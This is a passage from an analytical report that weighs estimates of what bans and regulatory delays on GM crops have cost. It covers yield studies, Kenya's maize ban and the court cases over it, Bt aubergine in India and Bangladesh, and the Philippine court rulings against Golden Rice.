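| Crop | Share of 2019 output due to GM seed | Extra output without bans | Share of potential realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% | 13% | 72% |
| Soybean | 5% | 4% | 56% |
| Maize | 7% | 28% | 20% |
| Rapeseed | 2% | 26% | 7% |

Hansen and Wingender attribute the contrast between cotton and maize to regulation. People don't eat cotton fibre, and growers can export it without special permission. The bans do the most harm in Sub-Saharan Africa, which is warm and poor, grows a lot of maize and cotton, and depends on farming for much of its income.

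### Why Europe probably lost little

Most of the EU is closer to the United States than to India in income and climate, so the relevant figures are in the right-hand columns of the yield table, which show no reliable gain for maize, rapeseed or soybean. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found that US yields of maize, cotton and soybean had risen at about the same rate before and after GM seed arrived, though it added that farmers could still have benefited from the seed. Bt maize narrowed the gap between actual and potential yield by 7 to 12 percent where corn borers were numerous, but made no difference where they were scarce. The report also cited an analysis of harvests in South Africa, Germany and Spain, mostly from 2002 to 2007, that detected no difference between Bt and conventional maize.

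The null result is not precise enough to rule out a useful gain. For maize in US-like conditions, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 8 percent over ten years to a gain of about 25 percent. Farmers can also gain without higher yields. Most American growers chose GM seed because it made pest and weed control cheaper, a saving that calculations based on yields leave out. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, puts the total gain in farm income since 1996 at $384.9 billion, of which 32 percent came from lower costs. Brookes works for PG Economics, a consultancy that has long produced such estimates. The total averages only about $13 billion a year because it counts farmers' income instead of the value of the harvest. European farmers gave up cheaper weed and insect control, and probably a modest amount of grain.

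This weakens a well-known estimate of how Europe's policy affected the climate. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim calculated in 2022 that growing GM crops on the American scale would let the EU avoid 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 7.5 percent of its farm emissions. As they explain in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*, nearly all of this comes from higher yields, since each extra tonne grown in Europe would spare land elsewhere. They assumed yield gains of 9.7 percent from insect resistance and 6.5 percent from herbicide tolerance, which are averages for industrialised countries from a meta-analysis. Gains that large are possible, but if Hansen and Wingender's central estimates are right, most of the saving disappears, because yields of maize, which accounts for 21 of the 33 million tonnes, would rise less than assumed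 and soybean yields would not rise at all.

### Prices, trade and the global total

Scheitrum, Schaefer and Nes (2020), in *Realized and potential global production effects from genetic engineering*, reached a total similar to Hansen and Wingender's. They estimated that GM crops brought farmers $57 billion in 2016 and that wide approval would add another $65 billion, most of it in the developing world. The two studies support each other less than the similar totals suggest, because Scheitrum, Schaefer and Nes found no significant effect on yields and a large one on the area planted, while Hansen and Wingender found the reverse. Hansen and Wingender suggest in their online appendix that the other team misclassified countries, counting as adopters some that had approved a GM crop but still prevented farmers from selling it, and leaving out others where farmers grew GM crops without formal approval.

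Both totals use existing prices for the missing grain, but those prices would fall if that much more reached the market. Noack and colleagues raise a related objection to the yield estimates. GM harvests have already lowered world crop prices, by 10 to 20 percent on one estimate they cite, and farmers in countries with bans may have responded by spending less on fertiliser. That would lower their yields and make approval look more beneficial than it was.

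Trade reduces the loss further. Many countries that ban planting GM crops still import them, and Hansen and Wingender found that a country's net exports of a crop rose after it approved the GM version. A country with a ban can therefore buy some of the grain it does not grow, but its farmers still lose the income, and a poor country may not be able to afford the imports.

*The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates these adjustments with a model of world farming and trade. In preliminary results from December 2025, GM seed raises the potential yield of maize worldwide by 39 percent on farms with plenty of machinery and chemicals, and by 46 percent on farms with little of either. Once farmers, traders and consumers adjust in the model, world maize output rises by only 1.2 percent, soybean output by 14 percent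 and cotton output by 11 percent. Crop prices fall by 1.3 percent, and total consumption of farm products rises by 0.28 percent.

The benefit is still not trivial, because higher yields also free land and labour. If yields rise by a quarter, a region that needs 100 tonnes of maize can grow it on a fifth less land. The model also leaves out animal feed, a major use of maize and soybeans, and its weed-control figure for GM maize comes from a comparison with untreated fields. The team had not yet run the scenario with today's bans in place, so its results cannot replace the $69 billion figure, but they do suggest that a figure calculated by holding prices fixed is too high.

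The $69 billion figure is also incomplete because it covers only four crops with two kinds of trait that are already on sale. Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate*, note that a company developed herbicide-tolerant wheat but never sold it, for fear of losing export markets. Drought-tolerant wheat, which farmers may now grow in Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and the United States, yielded about 6 percent more in Argentine trials and up to 16 percent more under drought and heat. Noack and colleagues cite an estimate that getting a new GM trait through regulation costs its developer more than $40 million, which is more than most public institutes and smaller firms can afford.

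### Pesticides, resistance and land

Hansen and Wingender's $69 billion estimate does not subtract any harm that the bans prevented. That harm depends heavily on the trait. Bt crops replace insecticide, and Noack and colleagues cite research from India finding that Bt cotton prevents millions of insecticide poisonings a year among smallholders. A ban on Bt cotton or maize in a country where farmers spray by hand would therefore harm farmers' health as well as reduce harvests.

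Herbicide-tolerant crops have a worse record. In Brazil, the spread of herbicide-tolerant soybeans brought much heavier use of glyphosate. Researchers who compared places there by how much glyphosate reached their water found that it raised infant mortality and the rates of premature birth and low birth weight. Another team linked the heavier spraying to childhood cancers. These harms have nothing to do with eating GM food, but the countries that kept herbicide-tolerant soybeans out avoided them.

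Some of the benefit also wears off as pests and weeds adapt. Seed companies have responded to glyphosate-resistant weeds with crops that also tolerate dicamba, a more volatile herbicide that can drift onto neighbouring fields. Corn rootworm, a major American pest, has evolved resistance to Bt maize. The overall toxicity of pesticides used on American GM crops fell at first and later rose again, partly because of this resistance. Subramanian (2023), in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, found that in the Ballari district of southern India, Bt cotton yields had stagnated in the second decade of use, the seed no longer raised profits, and harvests had become more sensitive to pests.

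If that were typical, a loss estimated ten years after approval would overstate the permanent loss. But Hansen and Wingender found that in countries that have grown GM crops since the 1990s, national yields were marginally higher after twenty years than after ten, so the gain had levelled off but not reversed.

It is unsettled whether GM crops spare land or use more of it. In *The Unexpected Impact of Genetically Modified Crops on Global Carbon Emissions*, Huang and You (2024) used difference-in-differences on 145 countries and found that GM crops raised farm emissions by 7.4 percent. Yields rose by 13.8 percent, but the harvested area of the main GM crops rose by 15 percent, often onto poorer land that needs more fertiliser. Hansen and Wingender found that only soybean area expanded, largely continuing a trend that began before GM seed. They attribute much of this expansion to China, which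 imported no soybeans in 1995 and now buys about a third of the world's crop. If farmers would have cleared the land anyway to meet Chinese demand, GM seed probably reduced the damage. But if cheaper weed control made the clearing profitable, as one study of Brazilian deforestation suggests, the bans may have saved some forest.

### How much of the loss is due to dread

Attributing the harvests lost under bans to public dread requires two more assumptions. One is that countries with bans would have gained as much as similar countries that approved GM crops. Hansen and Wingender call the timing of approval "approximately exogenous", meaning that it did not depend on where yields were heading. They cite accidents of history, such as the mad cow scandal in Europe and the slower procedures that let opposition build up in Peru. In their appendix, they compare approving and banning countries on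 13 characteristics from before GM crops, including income, climate and soil, and find no significant differences. Treating 1996 as the starting year for every adopter gives similar though less precise results.

These checks make it unlikely that the approving countries were already improving faster. They are worse at detecting whether those countries stood to gain more, perhaps because their pests were worse or their farmers keener. The maize estimate is the most vulnerable to this problem. The appendix shows no visible maize gain among countries with at least ten years of GM harvests. The gain appears only when Hansen and Wingender add the late adopters, all fairly poor. Their approval table dates the first harvests in Paraguay, Colombia and Vietnam to between 2013 and 2015. Maize probably makes up the largest part of the $69 billion, so much of the total depends on a few recent harvests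 in a few countries.

The other assumption is that public fear caused the bans. Hansen and Wingender think it largely did. They argue that the strength of public opposition when approval first came up mostly explains which countries ban GM crops today. Noack and colleagues also attribute the remaining bans mainly to perceived risks to health and the environment. But some bans had other motives. Mexico permitted GM soybeans in 2012 and withdrew permission almost at once because honey producers feared for their exports to the EU. Many African governments also ban GM crops to protect exports to Europe. Others objected on moral grounds or disliked foreign companies owning patents on seed.

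Let s be the share of the lost output that was caused by bans that would not exist without public dread. Dread then cost $69 billion × s. Nobody has measured s, so the shares below are illustrations. The last column assumes that falling prices would also have halved the value of the extra grain.

| Share of the loss due to dread | Cost in 2019 | Cost if falling prices halve the value |
|---|---|---|
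| 100% | $69 billion | $35 billion |
| 75% | $52 billion | $26 billion |
| 50% | $35 billion | $17 billion |
| 25% | $17 billion | $9 billion |

The share of losses due to public dread has to weight each ban by the harvest lost, so a ban in a hot country that grows a lot of maize counts for far more than one in Luxembourg. This matters because the best evidence of public alarm comes from Europe, where the bans reduced grain harvests only slightly, while the largest losses are in Africa, where export worries played a bigger part. If a fifth of the $69 billion arose where fear at home drove the ban, half where governments worried about European buyers, and the rest where other motives prevailed, then fear at home would have cost about $14 billion in 2019. Including the export bans, on the ground that European buyers were themselves afraid of GM food, would raise the figure to about $48 billion.

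## How delays to GM crops reached Africa and Asia

Opposition to GM crops began in rich countries, but most of the harvest lost to bans is in poor ones. The opposition spread through trade, because exporters feared losing European customers, through approval laws modelled on Europe's, and through international campaign groups. Some opponents also stopped crops by suing. These influences often overlap, so it is hard to say how much of a delay comes from fear of the crop itself.

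### Exports, laws and campaigners

Trade with Europe helped stop the planting of GM soybeans that Mexico had permitted in 2012. The permit covered parts of the Yucatán peninsula, where beekeepers sell much of their honey to Europe. Bees carry soybean pollen into honey, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that honey containing pollen from a GM crop needed authorisation as a GM food. Beekeepers and Maya communities sued, and planting stalled almost at once, though the government did not formally revoke the permit until 2017. The EU relaxed its honey rule in 2014, but Mexico's Supreme Court suspended planting in Campeche and Yucatán in 2015 for a different reason, that officials had not consulted indigenous communities.

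Zambia's government feared for the safety of GM food as well as for its exports. During the southern African drought of 2002, when nearly three million Zambians were short of food, it refused American maize that contained GM grain. President Levy Mwanawasa called the maize poison. Officials also worried that farmers would plant some of the kernels and that GM maize in Zambian fields would endanger exports to Europe. Milled grain cannot sprout, and Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted GM maize on the condition that it was milled. Zambia refused even milled grain, so its government was probably more worried about health than about trade. The World Food Programme found other grain for part of the shortfall, and the 2003 harvest was good. Nobody has established how many people died because of the refusal, if any did.

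Europe's cautious approach also served as a model for most governments outside the Western Hemisphere, according to *Viewpoint*, a review by Paarlberg, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) of why farmers do or do not adopt new kinds of seed. Even South Africa, which has grown GM maize for decades, decided in 2021 to regulate gene-edited crops as strictly as GM ones. Paarlberg's team suggest that the country's reliance on European buyers may be one reason.

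*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) describes how such rules caused delay. In 2000, Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and other countries signed the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving GM organisms across borders. They thought it required them to have a biosafety law before approving any GM crop, although it makes exceptions for countries without one. Opponents could therefore keep GM crops out by holding up the law. When Uganda's agricultural research organisation applied in 2000 to bring in Bt cotton and Bt maize, the national science council refused even confined field trials, partly because the country had no biosafety policy. South Africa had started field trials in 1989 and approved Bt cotton in 1997, before the opposition peaked.

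Campaigners also benefit from how governments weigh decisions that are hard to reverse. Wesseler's team modelled a regulator who knows a crop's benefits but is unsure of its wider risks, and who can wait to learn more. In the model, the regulator will give up a dollar of certain benefit to avoid a feared cost of only about 68 cents. Opponents may therefore be able to postpone a decision by raising fresh doubts shortly before it, without having to prove harm.

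### Kenya's ban and the lawsuits that followed it

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues reported that rats fed GM maize developed more tumours. The journal retracted the paper the following year because it had used too few rats to support its conclusions, but by then Kenya had acted. According to Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025), a Court of Appeal ruling, the Cabinet told the health minister on 8 November 2012 to prohibit imports of GM food and feed, and the open cultivation of GM crops, until a review had settled their long-term effects on health. This overrode a working approval system, since Kenya already had a biosafety law, passed in 2009, and a regulator, the National Biosafety Authority.

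A task force reported in 2014, but the government never published its findings. Research continued under the ban. Kenya approved Bt cotton for planting in 2020, and three Bt maize hybrids completed their national trials in 2021. In October 2022, during a severe drought, President William Ruto's new government lifted the ban and allowed farmers and importers to bring in white GM maize.

Opponents filed the first petition ten days later. The Law Society of Kenya and a farmers' group, the Kenya Peasants League, also filed petitions. On 15 December 2022 the High Court extended orders that froze the Cabinet's decision. It cited the precautionary principle, the principle that authorities should guard against serious harm before science has settled whether it will occur. The cases then went to two courts because a judge held that neither could hear all of them.

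The Environment and Land Court dismissed its case in October 2023. According to *Kenya* (Muganda, 2024), an article on the website of the pro-GM Alliance for Science, the court found that the petitioners had given no evidence of harm to health or the environment. In November 2024 the High Court struck out the remaining petitions, ruling that the first court had already decided the matter. The Peasants League appealed against that procedural ruling, and on 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal again suspended the lifting of the ban until it could hear the appeal.

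To win such an order, an applicant must show that the appeal is arguable, that it would be pointless if the government went ahead in the meantime, and that the public interest favours waiting, so the judges did not have to decide whether GM maize is dangerous. The Star (2025) reports that they were concerned that refusing the order would lead to unrestricted growing and importing of GM foods. The government's side had argued that every crop would still need the regulator's approval. According to a US Department of Agriculture note reported by OFI Magazine, the order paused both trade and cultivation. The High Court issued a separate order in another case soon afterwards, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Temporarily Stops Govt From Handling, Transferring, or Using GMO Maize*.

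In late 2026, Kenyan farmers still cannot buy Bt maize, five years after it passed its trials. The Star's *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures* (2026) reports that in June a legal officer of the regulator told reporters that cotton was the only GM crop approved for commercial growing, and described plans for trials of GM maize and potatoes. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that since July the regulator has required customs officers to hold all GM imports until it clears them.

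Another drought has made Kenya's ban on GM maize imports more harmful. Sihlobo (2026), in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, calculates that Kenya may need to import about two million tonnes of maize, half of what it consumes in a year. Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries grow in large quantities. South Africa has just had a record harvest and could export more than three million tonnes, but most of its maize is GM. Sihlobo is a South African agricultural economist, and South African growers would gain from the sale, but Kenya has a shortage regardless of who supplies the maize.

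Public fear explains this delay better than trade does. Kenya eats its maize and imports what it lacks, so it had no European maize market to protect. The Cabinet cited health as its reason for the ban, soon after an alarming study, and politicians later repeated claims that GM food would make men grow breasts. But the lawsuits were about more than safety. The petitioners complained that the government had lifted the ban without proper public participation (Leny, 2026, *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*). One of the groups involved says it aims to resist corporate control of seed, and proof of safety would not answer that objection.

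### What the delay cost Kenya

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 report, *Genetically modified crops in Kenya: The cost of delay*. Kovak, Ochugboju and colleagues put the cost of a five-year delay to three crops at $157 million, made up of $89 million for a potato resistant to late blight, $67 million for maize and $1.2 million for Bt cotton. The researchers work for organisations that promote or develop GM crops. One of these, the African Agricultural Technology Foundation, leads the project that produced the maize, and another, the International Potato Center, is developing the potato.

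Kovak's team used a standard economic model in which better seed lowers the cost of producing a tonne of grain. Farmers then grow more, the price falls, and growers and consumers share the gain. The model compares that gain with the cost of research, adjusting for inflation and discounting later years. The team ran it for each crop with and without a five-year delay and took the difference. They repeated this for three sets of assumptions. The table below gives the three sets for maize, and its last column is the difference between the two before it.

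| Scenario | Yield gain | Highest share of maize area | Change in input costs | Benefit without delay ($ million) | Benefit with delay ($ million) | Cost of delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5% | 40% | +6.1% | 47 | 33 | 14 |
| Medium | 10.3% | 60% | −1.0% | 218 | 151 | 67 |
| High | 15.7% | 72% | −4.5% | 445 | 308 | 137 |

The cost of delay is about 30 percent of the benefit in every row because of the study's method. The run without delay counts benefits up to 2029 and the delayed run up to 2034, so both cover the same number of harvests and nearly all of the loss comes from discounting. At the study's rate of 10 percent a year, delaying identical benefits by five years would cut their value by 38 percent (1 − 1/1.1⁵). The cut is probably smaller here because Kenya's maize market also grows in the model. If both runs stopped in the same year, the loss would be larger,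 since the delayed seed would have five fewer harvests.

The $89 million total includes losses from the potato, which the model has reaching farmers in 2028, so Kenyans could not have lost all of it by 2024. The Kenya News Agency's *Delayed adoption of advanced crops costs the country billions, study reveals* nevertheless reported the whole sum as a loss over the past five years. Without the potato, the medium estimate is about $68 million, a little over a dollar for each Kenyan. Ordinary slowness accounts for some of that loss. Kovak's team note that the regulator has often overrun its legal limit of 90 to 150 days, partly while waiting for developers to send more information.

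The Kenyan figures also cast doubt on Hansen and Wingender's estimate that GM seed raises maize yields by 64 percent in a country like India. Stem borers and fall armyworm, the pests that Bt maize targets, destroy 15 to 20 percent of Kenya's harvest on average. Preventing all of that loss would raise the harvest by 18 to 25 percent. Herbicide-tolerant seed could raise it further by improving weed control, but the extra gain would have to be very large to reach 64 percent. Hansen and Wingender's $69 billion total depends heavily on maize, so it may be too high as well.

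### Why estimates of lives lost vary so widely

Wesseler's team tried to estimate the harm to health as well as to incomes. Cowpeas are one of Nigeria's main sources of protein, and the team's best-known result is for a variety that resists the pod borer, a caterpillar that eats the plant's flowers and pods. They estimated that a one-year delay in approving this variety would cost Nigeria $33 million to $46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths.

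The two ranges differ in width because different factors vary in each. Both ends of the money range include the same $28 million of lost gains to farmers and consumers. The rest is the cost of stunting, the failure of undernourished children to grow normally, valued at $1,000 per stunted child. One method assumes that stunting falls in proportion to the extra calories, which puts its cost at $18.6 million. The other uses an earlier statistical estimate of how much food supply reduces stunting, which puts it at $5.2 million. Adding $28 million to each figure narrows the proportional gap between them. Both methods assume the new cowpea covers 40 percent of the crop's area after 20 years.

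The estimates of lives have no such fixed part. They also vary with the crop's final share of the area, between 40 and 100 percent, and the time taken to reach it, 10 or 20 years. The final share made much more difference. The 3,000 figure for Nigeria therefore rests on assumptions that nearly all favour the crop. It is a model result, and the study calls similar figures for Kenya theoretical. The headline of Wageningen University's press release for the study, *Unjustified delays in approving biotech crops take thousands of lives* (2017), has no such qualification.

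Some of the study's inputs look generous. It assumes that Nigerians would eat 4.5 kilograms more cowpea a year, a 25 percent increase, but lists a yield gain of only 12.5 percent. On the other hand, it counts only calories, although cowpea matters to poor families largely for its protein, and it leaves out the health benefits of spraying less insecticide.

*Opportunities for Orphan Crops* reports that Nigerian farmers began planting the cowpea in June 2021, four years later than its developers had hoped. At Wesseler's yearly rate, with the same 4 percent discounting, a four-year delay would cost about $125 million to $176 million. But that assumes the crop was otherwise ready in 2017, and field trials and seed production can also fall behind schedule.

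The same problem affects the study's Kenyan estimate of $419 million for a ten-year delay to Bt maize, which falls to $184 million with the second method for stunting. The estimate also assumes that farmers could have had the maize in 2006, whereas Kovak's team chose 2019. Kenya had no biosafety law until 2009 and no ban until 2012, so using 2006 attributes to regulation some years of delay that the ban did not cause.

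### Bt aubergine in India and Bangladesh

Comparing two neighbours that made opposite decisions on almost the same crop avoids some of these assumptions. Caterpillars of the fruit and shoot borer tunnel into aubergines (eggplants or brinjal), and South Asian growers spray heavily against them. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed a Bt aubergine that kills the insect, and India's regulator cleared it in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public hearings, many of them heated, in seven cities. In February 2010 he halted the crop's release indefinitely, citing public distrust and the lack of a scientific consensus.

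Mahyco had also donated the gene to Bangladesh's public agricultural research institute, which bred it into local varieties. The government approved four of these varieties in October 2013, and 20 farmers planted the first crop in early 2014. By 2018, about 27,000 farmers were growing Bt aubergine, close to a fifth of the country's aubergine farmers. The randomised trial that found large gains from the crop took place in Bangladesh.

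Bt aubergine worked in Bangladesh, and small farmers there wanted it, so a poor product does not explain India's refusal to allow it. Some Indian farmers evidently wanted it too, because in 2019 officials found it growing illegally in the northern state of Haryana. How much India lost is less certain, because its growers have different varieties and markets, and nobody has tested the seed there on the same scale as in Bangladesh.

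The two countries also differed in ways other than dread. In India the crop came from a private company partly owned by Monsanto, after years of argument over the price of Bt cotton seed. In Bangladesh a public institute distributed it, and farmers could save the seed. Bangladesh has not welcomed every GM crop. It received an application for Golden Rice, a GM rice that supplies vitamin A, in 2017 and had still not decided years later.

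### Weak seed systems and other causes

Paarlberg's team list trust in the supplier as one of six conditions that help new seeds spread. They compare GM crops with the high-yielding wheat and rice of the Green Revolution, which spread rapidly across Asia from the 1960s.

| Condition | Green Revolution seeds | GM seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wide agreement that more food is urgently needed | Yes, amid predictions of famine | No, after two decades of falling food prices |
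| Farmers see a benefit at once | Yes | Yes |
| People trust the supplier | Yes, charities and public institutes | No, companies with patents |
| No new fears about eating the food | Yes | No |
| No organised environmental opposition | Yes, the movement was too young | No |
| No simple test for the altered genes | Yes | No, test strips cost $4 to $6 |

Only the fourth and fifth rows are directly about public opposition, though the third is closely related. The last row matters because a government can enforce a ban only if inspectors can find the crop. Kenya fits the first row, since its Cabinet lifted the ban during a drought. But the comparison has only two main cases, and GM seeds failed on five conditions at once, so it cannot show which of the five mattered most. One of the review's authors works for Mahyco, and another works for an organisation that promotes GM crops.

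The review also contains evidence of obstacles in Africa besides opposition. Nobody feared eating the early Green Revolution crops, but they spread slowly there too, because most farmers had no irrigation or fertiliser and ate other staples. Kenyan critics of GM maize say their country's yields stay low despite good conventional hybrids because soils are poor and farmers cannot get enough fertiliser. Kovak's team cite an assessment in which Kenyan farmers who planted a conventionally bred drought-tolerant hybrid harvested 3.6 tonnes per hectare, while those who did not harvested 2.2. Even allowing for better farmers adopting it first, Kenya could gain more from spreading good conventional seed than the 10 percent it might gain from adding the Bt gene.

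Cotton is a useful check because the ban no longer holds it back. Six years after approval, Kenya's Bt cotton is still held back by expensive and unreliable seed supplies, costly inputs and outdated ginning mills. Burkina Faso adopted Bt cotton in 2008 and suspended it in 2016 because its varieties produced fibres that were too short, a fault that had little to do with fear. The choice of variety matters for potatoes as well. Kihiu, Ghislain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ex ante economic impact assessment of the 3R-gene potato in Kenya* that adding blight resistance to the popular variety Shangi would bring $8.2 million a year, while adding it to Tigoni would lose about $10,000.

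By 2024, eight African countries had approved at least one GM crop for cultivation, up from three growing them in 2018. The eight are South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Sudan and Eswatini, and the approved crops are cotton, maize, soybean and cowpea. Algeria, Madagascar and Zimbabwe still ban both imports and cultivation, according to Leny. In 2024 Nigeria became the second African country, after South Africa, to plant Bt maize commercially. Its seed comes from the same project as the hybrids delayed in Kenya, so measured harvests on Nigerian farms could soon replace some of the assumptions in the Kenyan estimates.

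## How much of Golden Rice's delay was due to opposition

Most GM crops help farmers by protecting harvests, but Golden Rice is meant to benefit the people who eat it. Supporters of GM crops often cite it as the clearest case of a delay that led to deaths. The human body converts beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, into vitamin A. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 a team led by Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg inserted genes that restart its production in the grain, which turns yellow.

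Many poor families in Asia eat little besides rice, so their children can run short of vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, cite estimates that more than 125 million children under five are deficient and that 250,000 to 500,000 go blind each year as a result. More than half of those who go blind die within a year. Deficiency also weakens children's resistance to common infections. Opponents of Golden Rice argue that better diets, vitamin capsules and fortified food would solve the problem more cheaply. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that these have been available for many years and the deficiency persists.

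The best-known evidence that the rice works is a feeding trial with Chinese children, published in 2012. It found that the children absorbed the rice's beta-carotene as well as they absorbed pure beta-carotene in oil, and that 60 grams of rice a day could supply about 60 percent of the vitamin A that China recommends for ages six to eight. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because of ethical failings in how the researchers ran the trial, not because of its data. Philippine government lawyers later said the rice could supply 30 to 50 percent of daily vitamin A needs.

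### From the laboratory to the Philippine courts

The project's supporters expected commercial varieties by 2002, but the first lines had only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice. In 2005 researchers at Syngenta, a Swiss seed company that had joined the project, produced lines with more than twenty times as much. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines and at national institutes then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. They started with one insertion, GR2R, but switched to another, GR2E, after disappointing yields in field trials around 2013.

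A Philippine Court of Appeals ruling (2024) and an account by PhilRice, the government's rice research institute, give the dates of the events that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | PhilRice applies to hold field trials and, with IRRI, to have the rice cleared as food |
| April 2017 | Greenpeace and Masipag, a group of farmers and scientists, protest and demand a hearing |
| February–May 2018 | Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States clear the rice as food |
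| May 2019 | The Philippines permits field trials |
| December 2019 | The Philippines clears the rice as food |
| July 2021 | The Philippines becomes the first country to permit commercial growing |
| April 2022 | The government registers the seed |
| October 2022 | Opponents petition the Supreme Court |
| April 2024 | The Court of Appeals, to which the Supreme Court had referred the case, revokes the growing permit |

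The Court of Appeals gave two main reasons. First, it held that judges must apply the precautionary principle when scientists are not fully certain how an activity affects the environment. Second, a local committee must assess the risks before a field trial, and it must include an elected local official. The court found that the committee in Isabela province had none when PhilRice applied in 2017. PhilRice added one in 2019, about two months after receiving the trial permit. Its witness pointed out that an original member had been an elected village councillor, but the court discounted this because she had signed as president of a rural club. The court therefore held that the trial permit was invalid, and so was the growing permit that depended on it.

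The requirement for an elected official resulted from an earlier lawsuit by some of the same opponents. In 2012 Greenpeace and Masipag sued to stop field trials of Bt aubergine. The Supreme Court ruled for them in December 2015, struck down the GM rules and froze all new applications until the government wrote better rules. The new rules, issued in 2016, put an elected official on each committee. The Supreme Court withdrew its ruling that July because the trials had already ended, but the new rules stayed in force, and eight years later they helped opponents stop Golden Rice.

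The Court of Appeals modified its decision in August 2024 but kept the ban on growing Golden Rice and Bt aubergine, according to the Inquirer. PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to overturn it, as Arcalas (2024) reported in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*. In December 2025 the US Department of Agriculture said that the appeal was still pending and the ban in force, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled since. Philippine regulators still approve other GM crops. In April 2026 they cleared a GM rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial growing, ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports. (ISAAA is a group that promotes crop biotechnology.)

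### Working out what India's government must have feared

Wesseler and Zilberman studied India, which has many vitamin-deficient children and had not approved Golden Rice. They asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense.

They used a real-options model, an earlier version of the one Wesseler's team applied to African crops. The model assigns a value to being able to postpone a decision, so waiting can make sense even when the expected benefits exceed the costs. For India, the calculation has four steps.

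1. **Benefits.** Wesseler and Zilberman assume that farmers could have had the rice in 2002. On the pessimistic assumptions of an earlier Indian study, it would save 5.57 million disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. That total covers all future years and discounts later ones at 3 percent. At $500 per life year, it is worth $2,784 million. Publicity would cost about $16 million and maintaining the varieties about $4 million, which leaves $2,764 million.
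2. **Going ahead.** The government also fears a one-off, irreversible cost, G, which stands for anything that makes it hesitate, from environmental damage to lost votes. If it goes ahead at once, it expects 2,764 − G.
3. **Waiting.** If it waits, it will eventually learn whether the fear was justified. The model sets the rate at which this happens, h, at 0.1 a year, so the answer takes ten years on average. With probability q, set at 0.5, the fear proves unfounded and the government then introduces the rice. Otherwise it never does. With μ = 0.02955 (the 3 percent discount rate in continuous form), waiting is worth

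 q × 2,764 × h/(μ + h) = 0.5 × 2,764 × 0.1/0.12955 ≈ $1,067 million.

4. **The threshold.** Waiting is better when 2,764 − G is less than 1,067, so when G is more than about $1,697 million. Spread over ten years at 3 percent interest, that is $199 million a year.

Because India waited to introduce Golden Rice, Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that its government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year. They treat this figure as an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

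Their estimate of lost life years does not depend on G, h or q. A ten-year delay postpones every future benefit by ten years, which reduces its value by 25.6 percent at their discount rate. That is a loss of 1.42 million out of 5.57 million life years. Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million life years, or about 204,000 a year for ten years. Both figures count life years rather than deaths, and one child's death accounts for dozens of life years.

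### What the two estimates depend on

The $199 million contains no information about opposition. It is 61 percent of the rice's estimated net value, converted to a yearly sum, and the percentage comes entirely from h, q and the discount rate. The calculation would give the same $199 million if nobody had protested and India had gone without Golden Rice only because the breeders had no usable seed. The model assumes that the government was choosing to wait and is used to estimate how strong its reasons were, so it cannot show that there was such a choice.

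The result also varies with q, for which there is no direct evidence. Applying the formula with other values gives:

| Chance that the fear proves unfounded (q) | Feared cost needed to justify waiting | Per year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2,124 million | $249 million |
| 50% | $1,697 million | $199 million |
| 70% | $1,270 million | $149 million |
| 100% | $630 million | $74 million |

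The needed cost falls as q rises because a government that expects good news loses less by waiting for it. The yearly figure can also mislead, because when the feared cost is spread over all future years, as the benefits are, it comes to about $50 million a year, compared with health benefits averaging $82 million. The equation also counts the whole of G against going ahead, even though it assumes even odds that G is zero. Weighting G by those odds would double the threshold. More favourable assumptions about health raise the threshold much further, to $11.6 billion.

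There is better evidence of the opposition's strength in India: it halted Bt aubergine, a crop that was ready. By 2024 India had still not allowed farmers to grow any GM food crop, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024). India would therefore plausibly have refused Golden Rice too.

The life-year estimate assumes that the rice was ready in 2002, that it works, and that people would eat it widely. The second assumption looks reasonable. India loses about 2.3 million life years a year to vitamin A deficiency, and in the pessimistic scenario the rice prevents only about 9 percent of that loss. The scenario also leaves out effects such as stunted growth, for which the evidence was incomplete. Doubts remain about how well badly undernourished children convert beta-carotene to vitamin A and how much beta-carotene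 survives storage and cooking. In 2019 Philippine opponents said an Indian study showed that the beta-carotene degraded so quickly that farmers would have to vacuum-pack the unmilled rice.

Hardly anyone has had the chance to buy Golden Rice, so it is largely unknown whether families would eat yellow rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) summarises a survey of 333 Filipino adults, in which the strongest predictors of willingness to eat the rice were reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it. But people's stated willingness to eat it is a poor guide to whether they will buy it every week.

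The weakest assumption is that Golden Rice was ready in 2002. Any variety sold that year would have come from the first lines, which had less than a twentieth as much beta-carotene as the later ones.

### Breeding problems or opposition

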